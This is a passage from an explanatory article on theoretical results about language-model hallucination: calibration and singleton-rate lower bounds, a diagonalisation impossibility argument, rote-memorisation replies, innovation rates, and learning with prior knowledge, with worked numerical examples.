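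To see what the factor N does, suppose there are a billion false statements about lunches for each true one, and half of a million posts state a fact that appears nowhere else. For a calibrated model and 99% confidence, the stronger bound gives an error rate of at least 49.4%, since its third term is negligible and its last term is 0.6 percentage points. In the weaker bound, the third term is 300 × 10⁶/10⁹, or 30 percentage points, which lowers the minimum error rate to 19.4%. With ten million posts and the same m, the stronger bound rises to 49.8%, while the third term of the weaker bound grows to 300 percentage points and pushes that bound below zero.

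The weaker bound is therefore useful only when ln N is much smaller than s. Das and Srivastava restate it in terms of the missing mass itself and show that it becomes vacuous at every confidence level once N exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements for each true one, which is about a billion posts in this example. They note that someone might hope, because of this, that a large enough corpus would prevent hallucination. Their own bounds do not depend on N or assume regular probabilities, and instead use the rate at which a model produces statements from outside its training data.

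Suppose statements absent from the training data make up 20% of the world's text. A calibrated model must then produce such unseen statements about 20% of the time, and nearly all of those it produces will be false because few of the possible unseen statements are true.

However, calibration constrains only the average within each group of statements, so a model can shift some probability from unseen statements to seen ones. If a seen statement has a frequency of 0.001 and an unseen one has a frequency of 0.003, a model that gives both a probability of 0.002 is still calibrated. The expected shift is at most the number of seen statements multiplied by the highest expected frequency of any unseen statement.

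With regular probabilities, the unseen statements share the missing mass equally, so each has a tiny expected frequency. Without that assumption, we know only that a statement's expected frequency cannot exceed its chance of being true. There may be up to N seen statements, and multiplying by this number introduces the N in the third term.

Kalai and Vempala also prove that the stronger bound cannot be much improved. They construct a learner that outputs a random unseen statement with probability m and otherwise repeats a random fact from the training data. Its error rate never exceeds m, and its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/γ)/N) with probability 1 − γ. The learner would be a poor language model because it repeats rare and common facts equally often, but its existence rules out any general lower bound well above m for nearly calibrated models.

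For birthdays, even the stronger bound is almost useless at 99% confidence. Its third term is 300/364, or about 82%, so we would learn nothing unless more than 82% of the training documents stated a birthday that appears only once. This assumes r is 1, and at the more realistic value of 5 the term would exceed 400%. At 90% confidence, with r still at 1, the term falls to about 8%. The third term contains 1/γ because the proof bounds only the expected shortfall and converts it into a probability with Markov's inequality, which is very general but often loose.

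### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The arbitrary-facts theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers prompts and abstentions, and it gives a much better bound for birthdays. It is Theorem 2 in the 2025 preprint and Theorem 3 in the journal version.

In its setting, each prompt c has a set of possible answers, and one is chosen as correct uniformly at random, independently for each prompt. The training text gives the correct answer to c with probability α_c and otherwise has "I don't know". Each fact has only one wording. Prompts can appear with any frequencies, so some people's birthdays may come up thousands of times and others hardly ever.

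A prompt is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, where "I don't know" does not count as an answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Suppose two of ten training examples are about Cho's birthday, one with the date and the other with "I don't know". Cho's prompt is a singleton. If the only example about Fay's birthday has "I don't know", Fay's prompt is not a singleton.

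The denominator is the number of training examples, not the number of different prompts. In the original sample of ten documents, three of the six people appear only once, so the rate is 3/10 rather than 3/6. Kalai and colleagues say, in summary, that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is correct only if we count each fact every time it occurs. The error rate is also weighted by frequency, so a birthday counts for more if users ask about it often.

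Let K be the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. With probability at least 99%, every learner produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With L as the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt, there is also an efficient learner whose model has δ = 0 and, with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(L + 1) + 13/√N.

This learner memorises every answer in its training data. For other prompts, it abstains with the same probability as in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. This requires knowing α_c. The small reduction of sr/(L + 1) comes from correct guesses. The model that had memorised 800 birthdays and guessed the other 200 works in the same way.

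Together, the two bounds mean that when N is large, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts is close to the singleton rate. A less capable model may do much worse. Miao and Kearns have tested the predicted relationship experimentally.

### Drawing the answers after training

The lower bound combines the reduction from generation to classification with a minimum for the misclassification rate, err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues find that minimum by treating the random choices as if they were made in a different order.

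Suppose Fay's birthday is chosen at random before training, and no training example reveals it. The learner would produce the same model whatever the date was, so we can instead choose the date after training without changing the probability of any outcome.

The classifier built from the model is fixed by then, so the earlier count of accepted dates applies, and the classifier's expected misclassification rate on Fay's birthday is one half.

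The same is true of every prompt without an answer in the training data. Let MM be the probability that a new training example would answer one of these prompts. This is the missing mass, adjusted to ignore abstentions. If each such prompt contributes an expected error of one half, the expected value of err_iiv is at least MM/2. The reduction doubles err_iiv, so the lower bound on the error rate is about MM. Replacing MM with its estimate, sr, gives the main term of the theorem. The correction 2/K is the reduction's k/K with k = 2, because each prompt has two valid responses.

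This result holds on average, so a classifier might do better by luck. If a single prompt made up most of the missing mass, one lucky guess could remove most of the error. But a prompt that common would almost certainly have appeared in the training data. If an answer to a prompt occurs once in every 51,000 examples in the training distribution, a million examples would contain about 20 such answers on average, and the chance that they contain none is about three in a billion.

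The missing mass must therefore be spread over many prompts, each with a small share. Their answers are independent, so chance deviations largely cancel out. Kalai and colleagues bound the remaining deviation with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities. This gives a much tighter bound than Markov's inequality, but it assumes independence, which real facts may not satisfy.

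For birthdays, the correction for valid answers falls from 82 percentage points in the earlier framework to 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. Requiring higher confidence also weakens the bound less than before. The general version, in the supplement to the journal paper by Kalai and colleagues, subtracts 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ appears only inside a logarithm.

### How much data does the bound need?

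The term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N allows for chance variation in the training data and the answers. The table shows the minimum error rate for any perfectly calibrated model, and the guarantee for the learner that memorises and guesses, when the singleton rate is 20% and each question has 364 wrong dates.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate | Guaranteed maximum for the memorising learner |
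|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | below 0 | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bound is vacuous with 10,000 examples and rises above zero only at about 330,000. With a million examples, it is still less than half the singleton rate. Lowering the confidence level from 99% to 90% would raise that bound only from 7.7% to 9.1%.

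A model can make many errors even when the bound is vacuous. With 10,000 examples, a calibrated model that has memorised everything it has seen and guesses the rest will be wrong about as often as it meets an unfamiliar question. The bound is vacuous because the proof allows a large margin for chance, and cutting that margin from 11.8% to 1.5% takes a hundred times as much data.

N is the number of training examples, each with a prompt and a response, not the number of words or tokens. If we apply the theorem only to birthdays, N is the number of training examples about birthdays. So even a corpus of trillions of words may contain too few examples of a narrow type of fact, such as dissertation titles from one small department, for the theorem to give a minimum error rate.

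### Facts that recur and facts that follow from others

More data can also lower the singleton rate. Suppose each training example gives the birthday of one of 1,000 people, all equally likely to appear. With 1,000 examples the expected singleton rate is about 37%, but with 5,000 it is only 0.7%, because nearly everyone has appeared several times. The theorem then gives no useful minimum error rate, and a model that memorised its training data would rarely err.

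Kalai and Vempala give three reasons to expect many facts to appear only once, even in a corpus drawn from most of the web. Developers remove duplicate documents, many public meeting notes contain unremarkable details that nobody repeats, and in data that follow a power law, a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. The power-law pattern alone does not show that the error rate must stay high, because the lower bound on that rate depends on facts that appear once as a share of all training examples. That share can shrink as the dataset grows if common items account for more and more of the examples.

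For facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday, the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Kalai and Vempala apply this to invented references to books and articles, a notorious kind of hallucination. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Few references, other than those to very recent papers, should therefore be singletons, so the statistical argument does not explain why models invent them.

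They suggest that limited capacity may be responsible, since a model also has to store a vast number of other facts. If so, letting the model consult a database could help even if the database contained only facts from the training data. Such a database would not help with facts that the training data lacks.

Kalai and Vempala also state their stronger bound separately for each type of fact, because rates of repetition differ widely between types. With k types, the third term becomes 3ke^(−s)/γ and the last becomes √(6 ln(6k/γ)/N). The same calibrated model might then have to err on about half of its statements about lunches but have no such minimum error rate for references.

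The theorem also excludes facts that a learner can derive from others. Suppose the training data includes Eli's birthday and the fact that Eli and Fay are twins. We can no longer choose Fay's birthday after training, because a different birthday for Fay would have meant a different one for Eli, and so different training data. A classifier could then do better than a coin toss on Fay's birthday even though no document contains it.

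Some facts overlap only partly. For example, the post about the tuna sandwich implies that its subject has eaten at that restaurant at least once, a separate statement that may not appear in the data. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that facts with even a mild systematic component may violate their regularity assumption.

Arithmetic, by contrast, follows rules. The inequality 572 < 120523 may never have appeared in any document, and the same is true of a book title that a model has just made up. But a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can produce new inequalities that are all true, whereas nearly every new book title would be a fabrication. Missing data therefore cannot explain why a model that has seen plenty of examples of a rule still gets it wrong.

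## What if a rule exists but the model cannot learn or compute it?

A model may fail to apply a rule even after seeing plenty of examples of it. There may be no parameter values that let the model express the rule. If such values exist, training may fail to find them. Or applying the rule may take more computation than any model can carry out. More data may help if training has missed the rule, but it cannot help if the model is unable to express it.

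### Rules that a model cannot express

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, and the model's design determines which distributions those parameters can produce. Parameters θ produce the distribution p̂_θ. Each combination of θ and a threshold t gives a recogniser, which accepts response r to prompt c if p̂_θ(r | c) is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues call the set of these recognisers G, and define opt(G) as the lowest misclassification rate that any of them achieves on the Is-It-Valid problem.

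If opt(G) is large, even the best parameters give a poor recogniser, and the reduction from generation to classification gives

err ≥ 2·opt(G) − k/K − δ.

The term k/K makes this bound useless for questions with only two options, but the separate theorem for multiple-choice questions covers them. It requires each prompt to have exactly one valid response, so "I don't know" counts as an error. If every prompt has at least C options,

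err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G).

The bound does not include the calibration gap δ, so it holds for every model in the family, calibrated or not. The factor in front of opt(G) is 1 for two options and 1.5 for four, and approaches 2 as the number of options grows. opt(G) is at most ½, because a threshold of 1 rejects everything and so misclassifies only the valid half of the test. The bound is therefore at most 1 − 1/C, the error rate of a model that picks one of C options at random.

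The proof, which also appears in the supplement to the journal version by Kalai and colleagues, works for any model and chooses the threshold t at random between 0 and 1. The recogniser accepts a response when t is below the model's probability for it, so a response with probability 0.7 has a 70% chance of acceptance. The recogniser rejects the correct answer to c with probability 1 − p̂(correct answer | c), which is also the probability that the model answers c wrongly, because every other response is an error. Its average over prompts is err. Valid answers make up half the test, so they contribute err/2 to the expected misclassification rate.

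In the other half, the test draws one of at least C − 1 errors, each with the same chance. The model's probabilities for these errors add up to its chance of answering c wrongly, so the recogniser accepts a randomly drawn one with at most that chance divided by C − 1. This half contributes at most err/(2(C − 1)), and the total is

expected misclassification rate ≤ ½ · err · (1 + 1/(C − 1)) = ½ · err · C/(C − 1).

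At least one threshold must do as well as the average, and opt(G) cannot be higher than the rate at that threshold. Rearranging gives the theorem. The argument would fail if "I don't know" were valid, because a model could then give the correct answer zero probability without making an error.

Trigram models, which dominated language modeling in the 1980s and 1990s, cannot express some simple rules of grammar. For example, "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" by "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability after either one.

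The Is-It-Valid test draws the four combinations of prompt and response equally often, and two of them are correct. Any recogniser in the family must accept "her mind" after both prompts or after neither, so it classifies one of those two combinations correctly and the other incorrectly. The same is true of "his mind". Every recogniser therefore has a misclassification rate of ½, so opt(G) is ½. With C = 2, the minimum error rate is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

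If the model gives "her mind" probability q and "his mind" probability 1 − q after both prompts, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first prompt and q after the second. Its average error rate is therefore ½ for every q.

Training on a million more sentences about people losing their minds would not change this result. A model that predicted each word from the previous eight could use "She", but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible contexts would rise from 10⁸ to 10³². Kalai and colleagues note that the data such models need grows exponentially with context length. The larger model could express the rule, but most contexts would appear too rarely in its training data for it to learn the rule.

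For a modern model, opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate over all settings of billions of parameters, too many for anyone to search. Any trained model's misclassification rate is an upper bound on opt(G) for its family. Experiments can therefore show that opt(G) is small, but a model's high misclassification rate does not show that opt(G) is large.

### Rules that training does not find

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to reply with just the number if it knew. In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains one D. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, counted letters reliably. It spelled out the word and checked each letter in turn.

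Counting letters is difficult for models partly because they receive text as tokens. DEEPSEEK may arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K, so a model that answers immediately needs the number of Ds in each token and has to add these numbers. A table of the letters in each token would be enough for this, so the rule is short. Spelling out the word first makes the task simpler still, because the model can then count the letters one by one.

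Assuming that V3 and R1 had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is the better model for this task. They consider another explanation, that such questions are rare in training text, but think it less important because reasoning models answer them correctly. The trials do not show whether V3 was incapable of counting letters in a single step or had not learned to. The instruction to give only a number also kept V3 from writing out its work, which R1 could do before answering. The trials are more than a year old, so they are not evidence of how well current models count.

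Slightly older experiments give clearer examples of models failing to learn a rule during training. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, asked five models to list every string of a given length that can be made from a given set of letters. A model succeeded if at least one of its three attempts produced a complete list. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 243 five-letter strings made from a, b and c, but failed when the letters were x, y and z. Both tasks need the same amount of computation, so the most likely explanation is that the model had not learned a general procedure.

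None of the five models listed all 128 seven-letter strings made from a and b. Xu and colleagues present this as support for a claim about computing time, since the list doubles with each extra letter and must eventually become too long for any existing model. This growth does not explain the failure at seven letters, because the whole answer is 896 characters, well within the amount of text each model could handle.

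Xu and colleagues also gave the models five examples of picking out a character at a fixed position in a string. All five models could return the first character, even from strings of 1,024 characters, but none could reliably return the fifth character of strings with 256 characters or more. Xu and colleagues prove that some model can learn this task without error. They suggest that the training data had too few examples of counting and indexing, or that the models had not reached the limits of their abilities.

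### Rules that take too long to apply

Two people who share a secret key can use it to encrypt a message into a ciphertext that only they can decrypt. Kalai and colleagues imagine training text made up of questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is the ciphertext of a random message and the answer is that message. One rule, decryption with the key, connects every question to its answer. With an ordinary cipher, a few examples may be enough to determine the key, but finding it could mean trying every possibility, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

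If the cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell a correct pair of ciphertext and message from a random incorrect pair much better than a coin toss. Telling them apart is the Is-It-Valid problem for decryption. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier β-breaks the cipher if its misclassification rate is at most (1 − β)/2, so that β is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier. Each question has two valid responses, the correct message and "I don't know". If there are M possible messages, the other M − 1 are errors. For any model whose recogniser does not β-break the cipher, the reduction gives

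err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ.

Suppose each message is 20 bits long, so there are about a million possible messages. Suppose also that the recogniser cannot get its misclassification rate down to 49.5%, which corresponds to β = 0.01. A model with δ = 0 must then give a wrong message about 99% of the time. It is easy to achieve δ = 0, since a model can do it by picking messages at random.

"I don't know" is still a valid answer, because the model cannot decrypt the message. As with the birthdays, a model that always abstains has a large calibration gap (here δ is 1), so the lower bound falls below zero. The hard computation forces errors only if the model tries to match the training answers.

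The decryption bound gives an error rate because a secure cipher is hard to break for typical messages. Many other hardness results concern only the worst case. For example, the subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. No algorithm can answer every case correctly in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length) unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

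Xu and colleagues include subset sum among the tasks on which all existing models must hallucinate, because those models run in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in some cases, but those cases could be so rare that nobody ever asks about them.

### A truth chosen to contradict the model

The central theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to every computable model, whatever its speed, design or training data. A model is computable if a computer can always finish calculating its output. The paper represents the truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to each possible prompt. A model is also a function from prompts to outputs, and its state changes as it trains on more examples of f. The paper defines a model as hallucinating with respect to f if, in every state, it gives a wrong output for at least one prompt.

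This definition is far stricter than those in the statistical work. A model counts as hallucinating if it makes even one mistake among infinitely many possible prompts. A correct answer in different words is a mistake, because f allows only one output per prompt, and so is "I don't know" unless f assigns that output to the prompt. However, a model may make any finite number of mistakes during training and not count as hallucinating, if it eventually reaches a state in which it makes none.

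The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose we list all the states of the models being considered as ĥ₀, ĥ₁, ĥ₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We choose f so that its output for s₀ differs from ĥ₀'s answer, its output for s₁ differs from ĥ₁'s answer, and so on. The table shows the start of such a list, with numbers as answers.

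| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of ĥ₀ | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Answer of ĥ₁ | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Answer of ĥ₂ | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct answer f | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Each correct answer is one more than the number on the diagonal, so every state is wrong at least once. To make every state wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer for each prompt that differs from the answers of all the states up to that point in the list. The numbers in the table already meet this condition. For s₂, for instance, the correct answer of 4 differs from 1, 5 and 3. If the list continues this way, ĥ₀ is wrong about every prompt, ĥ₁ about every prompt from s₁ onwards, and ĥ₂ about every prompt from s₂ onwards.

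The same argument works for a list of a single model's states, so for every computable model there is some truth that it never learns completely. That truth depends on the model, though, and need not resemble the actual world. For example, a calculator that always adds correctly would count as hallucinating if the truth were defined so that 3 + 8 is 12.

In one of their examples, the truth is a ranking, such as one of films. After training on every comparison among the films so far, the model has to predict which of the next two ranks higher. The proof then defines the ranking as the opposite of the model's prediction, which it can do because both orders are consistent with the training data. The training data doesn't determine the answer to a question about an unseen birthday either, but that answer is random, whereas here an adversary chooses it so that the model is wrong every time.

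Xu and colleagues also prove that if the possible truths all belong to a collection that a computer program can list, some model can learn any one of them perfectly from a finite number of examples. The impossibility therefore applies to a model that must be able to learn every computable function. They conclude that real models will hallucinate when people use them as general problem solvers. They exempt models that consult a database or other external source, because these receive information about f beyond the training examples.

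The argument doesn't assign probabilities to prompts, so it gives no error rate, and Xu and colleagues list this among its limitations. Suppose users send the prompt s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth, and so on. A state that was right about the first 20 prompts and wrong about all the rest would make infinitely many mistakes, but it would be wrong on only about one in a million of the prompts users send.

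### Making the errors rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth about which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many prompts. They also prove that, for every truth, including the one they constructed, and every distribution of prompts, a certain training method can bring the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily close to zero.

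The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts the model will later receive. Every answer in them must be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say it would essentially be enough for the most common answer to each prompt to be acceptable. There must also be enough examples, and to know in advance how many, a developer needs some guarantee about the length of prompts, for instance that more than 99% of them have at most ten characters. Without such a guarantee, the error rate still approaches zero as examples are added, but no fixed number is enough for every distribution.

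The model in the proof works by rote memorisation. It stores every prompt in its training data with an answer, and returns an empty string for any other prompt. To get the error rate below 2%, we can ignore prompts of more than ten characters, which make up less than 1% of the total. There are finitely many shorter prompts, and we can also ignore the rarest of these, up to a combined probability of just under 1%. Each remaining prompt is common enough that a sufficiently large sample will almost certainly contain it.

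A "sufficiently large" training set is enormous. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ strings of up to ten characters. The proof requires roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ training examples for the error rate to be below 2% with 98% probability, and each extra character in the length limit multiplies that number by about 27.

No training method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues show that for every training method with too little data, there is some truth and some distribution of prompts for which the expected error rate is at least one half. If the truth can be any function, the answers to some prompts cannot be inferred from the answers to others, so each answer is like an arbitrary fact. The researchers conclude that proving a model can succeed with realistic amounts of data would require an assumption about the structure of natural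 language. They do not claim that practical models need exponential amounts of data.

Suzuki and colleagues' theorem is therefore an effective reply to the diagonal argument, but it does not guarantee low error rates in practice. They say that if hallucinations are common, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, including its running time. They defend the word "negligible" by comparison with data compression, where a tiny probability of losing information is usually acceptable, but they concede that the acceptable risk depends on the application.

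The result is also compatible with the lower bounds for arbitrary facts, because the two differ in the amount of training data they assume. For any fixed distribution of prompts, the missing mass approaches zero as the sample grows, and the minimum error rate falls with it. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's work for a different reason, saying that it concerns training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world, but Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents come from the world's own text.

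Both the diagonal argument and the reply to it allow for cases where "I don't know" is an unacceptable answer. If it were acceptable for every prompt, a model could always give that answer, and the diagonal argument would fail. The memorising model would also no longer need its enormous training set. If it answered "I don't know" instead of returning an empty string, it would make no errors after a single training example, but it would give that answer to almost every prompt.

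## Can a model avoid errors by abstaining or giving up calibration?

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem relating generation to classification accounts for this by subtracting the calibration gap, δ, from its lower bound on the error rate. The bound is therefore informative only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small.

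### Why pretraining reduces the calibration gap

Let a be the share of the model's output that lies above the theorem's probability threshold, and b the share of the training distribution that does, so that δ = |a − b|. Now multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by a number s, and divide all the probabilities by sa + 1 − a so that they again add up to 1. If L(1) is the original cross-entropy loss, the loss after this rescaling is

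L(s) = L(1) − b ln s + ln(sa + 1 − a).

The term −b ln s comes from multiplying by s, which affects a share b of the text, and the last term comes from the division, which affects every string. The derivative of the loss is −b/s + a/(sa + 1 − a). At s = 1 this equals a − b, so its size is δ.

Suppose strings above the threshold have 90% of the probability under the model but only 80% under the training distribution. The derivative of the loss at s = 1 is then 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 reduces the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 4/9, where the strings above the threshold have 80% of the probability, and it is about 0.044 lower there than at s = 1. If δ is not zero, some rescaling reduces the loss, so the model cannot be at a minimum of the loss.

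This argument requires a family of models that can make the adjustment, at least approximately, and a training method that finds it. Some systems cannot make it. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It has no parameter that would make it guess more often, so the argument gives no reason to expect its δ to be close to zero.

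An auditor can estimate δ without checking whether any string is true. The auditor only needs to sample training text and the model's output, and compare the fraction of strings above the threshold in each.

### Two models that make no errors

Two models from the earlier birthday examples make no errors, and each has a δ of 0.2. One gives the correct date for the 800 people it has learned about and says "I don't know" for the other 200.

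Pretraining would push this model towards guessing, because the training text always gives a date. If the model never gives a date for the 200 people, its loss is infinite. If it outputs "I don't know" 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 365 dates, its loss on each of these questions is ln 36,500, or about 10.5. A model that always guesses has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9.

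The other model takes no prompts and only repeats a training sample that covers 800 of the 1,000 people. On that sample, its gap is zero and its loss is as low as possible. On new text from the same distribution, its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a fifth of that text. The derivation for δ uses the average loss over the whole distribution, but developers train on a finite sample. The derivation therefore applies only if training also reduces the loss on new text.

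Adding abstentions to the training text would not stop a calibrated model from guessing. Suppose the text pairs half of the questions about the 200 unfamiliar people with "I don't know" and the other half with the correct date. A calibrated model that has not learned these dates will also abstain half the time and guess otherwise, so it will be wrong on almost 10% of all questions, half the earlier error rate. The rate would fall to zero only if the text paired "I don't know" with exactly the questions this particular model cannot answer. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that clean text with plenty of abstentions would solve most of the problem.

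The theorem therefore constrains calibrated base models, not every system that produces text. Kalai and colleagues make this point in a heading of their preprint, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." They add in the journal version that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated.

"Poorly calibrated" here means only that the model's output differs from the training distribution, not that the model misjudges its chance of being right. A model needs good estimates of that chance to abstain on the right 200 people. Kalai and colleagues point out that making such estimates can be easier than answering correctly. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

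Calibrated confidence does not prevent errors by itself. A model that answers every question wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has perfectly calibrated confidence.

### Innovation as a source of errors

A model can give up calibration and still make errors. The model that always gives the same wrong date for each of the 200 unfamiliar people also has a δ of 0.2, yet is wrong about all of them. Das and Srivastava identify a simpler property that accounts for the difference. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data, and say a model innovates if this rate is above zero.

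They work in Kalai and Vempala's framework, which has no prompts and assumes that true statements are sparse and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It has no special rule for abstentions, so a model can say "I don't know" without innovating only if the training text contains that response. Das and Srivastava prove the following chain:

calibration and missing mass → innovation → errors, with high probability.

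If there is any missing mass, some true statement is absent from the training data. A calibrated model gives each statement the average frequency of its group, so it must give this unseen statement some probability and therefore innovates. Few unseen statements are true, so any that it produces is probably false. Conversely, every training statement is true, so a model can make an error only by innovating.

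To state their bounds, let inn be the innovation rate, T the largest possible number of true statements, U the number of unseen statements, and γ the allowed probability that the bound fails. Provided that γ is greater than T/U, with probability at least 1 − γ,

err ≥ inn × (1 − T/(γU)).

The proof uses Markov's inequality. Each unseen statement has at most a T/U chance of being true, so the expected fraction of the model's innovations that are true is at most T/U. The inequality then implies that the actual fraction exceeds T/(γU) with probability at most γ.

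We can test this on the model that has learned 800 birthdays and guesses the other 200. Without prompts, guesses make up 20% of its output, so inn is 0.2. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,200 unseen ones. Some unseen statements are about five times as likely to be true as the average one, and Das and Srivastava allow for this by multiplying T/(γU) by 5. At 90% confidence the minimum error rate is

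0.2 × (1 − 5 × 1,000/(0.1 × 364,200)) ≈ 17.3%.

The true rate is just under 20%. With the same allowance, Kalai and Vempala's stronger bound subtracts about 41 percentage points and falls below zero, which makes it vacuous. The new bound does better because its correction is a fraction of the innovation rate, but it is also vacuous at 99% confidence.

A different bound works when γ has to be as small as T/U. With probability at least 1 − T/U,

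err ≥ inn/(T + 1).

If no unseen statement accounts for more than 1/(T + 1) of the model's innovations, then even if T of these statements are true, together they account for at most T/(T + 1), and the rest are errors. If one statement does account for more than 1/(T + 1), it is false with probability at least 1 − T/U, and the model makes that error often enough to satisfy the bound. A model is therefore likely to make errors whether it spreads its innovations widely or concentrates them on a few statements.

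Das and Srivastava also express their results in terms of the missing mass, MM, and the miscalibration, Mis. With probability at least 1 − γ,

err ≥ MM/(T + 1) − 1/(γU) − Mis.

They also derive a version from the bound that holds with probability at least 1 − T/U:

err ≥ MM/(T + 1)² − Mis/(T + 1).

These bounds hold for training sets of any size, but the minimum error rates they give are very low. Suppose there are ten million true statements about lunches and half of the distribution is missing from the training data. The first of these bounds then gives a minimum error rate of about 0.000005% for a perfectly calibrated model, and a miscalibration of one in 20 million is enough to reduce that minimum to zero.

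The proof has to divide by T + 1 because a calibrated model can move nearly all of an unseen statement's probability to seen statements in the same group. These bounds therefore show that a perfectly calibrated model must make some errors, but they give almost no information about how many.

Das and Srivastava conclude that more data cannot eliminate errors once a model innovates. This holds for a fixed innovation rate, but more data can also lower the rate, since more of the facts the model needs are then in its training data. Das and Srivastava extend the idea to models that search external documents by treating those documents as part of the training data. Such a system can still err if it produces statements found in neither the documents nor the original training data.

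They tested the link on simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each new text could be a review. For every judge, the share of texts that failed was close to the innovation rate. This is only weak evidence about factual errors, because a coherent review can still be untrue.

Das and Srivastava's definition also counts a new wording of a known fact as an innovation. When they excluded texts very similar in meaning to a training review, the innovation rate still followed the judges' ratings closely.

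A more serious limitation is that the argument applies only to arbitrary facts. A model that has learned to compare numbers can generate new comparisons without making errors, so facts that follow a rule need a different framework.

### What prior knowledge can do

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) don't assume that the model is calibrated or that facts are equally likely. They ask whether a learner trained only on true statements can find a model that rarely errs. Their main impossibility result is about a learner choosing between only two models.

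In their example, the statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One model outputs random numbers from the lower half, and the other does so from the upper half. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is true, but only a finite random selection of those in the upper half are. The lower model then never errs. The upper model errs with probability 1, because a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing in a finite set. In the other possible world, the halves are swapped.

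In both worlds, 50% of the training statements come from the true numbers in each half. Suppose there are 1,000 training statements and the finite selection contains 100 million numbers. About 500 of the statements come from that selection, and the chance that any number repeats among them is about 0.1%. If no number repeats, the learner can't tell from the data which half is completely true, so it can only guess which model is safe.

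However large the training set, an adversary can prevent repeats by choosing a larger finite selection. Wu and colleagues prove that for every learning method and training set size, there is a world in which the method has a greater than one-third probability of picking the model that always errs.

This is a worst-case result, because the adversary chooses the world after learning how much data there will be. It also depends on the learner having only two models to choose from, neither of which can abstain or repeat the training data. Wu and colleagues call a learner proper if it must choose from a fixed family of models, and improper if it may produce any distribution. An improper learner can always avoid errors by repeating its training data, so Wu and colleagues also require its model to be as informative as the training distribution. One of their measures of information is the probability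 that the model produces a statement outside the training sample, which is Das and Srivastava's innovation rate.

An improper learner can meet this requirement if it knows a collection of possible sets of true statements that includes the actual set and has finite VC dimension d. The learner discards every set that leaves out a training statement. It then chooses the most informative distribution whose error rate would be at most ε under every remaining set.

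The actual set of true statements always remains, so the chosen model's error rate is at most ε. With enough examples, the training distribution itself also satisfies the condition with high probability, and the learner's choice must then be at least as informative. The number of examples needed is at most proportional to

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/γ))/ε,

where γ is the allowed probability of failure. For some collections, a learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the procedure is computationally efficient.

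For example, suppose the rule is that everyone aged t or over is an adult, where t is unknown, and the training data includes people aged 21, 34 and 52 as adults. Then t is at most 21, so a model can safely generate the new statement that a 40-year-old is an adult, which is true under every rule that fits the data. The model needs no examples labelled false, because the form of the rule was fixed in advance.

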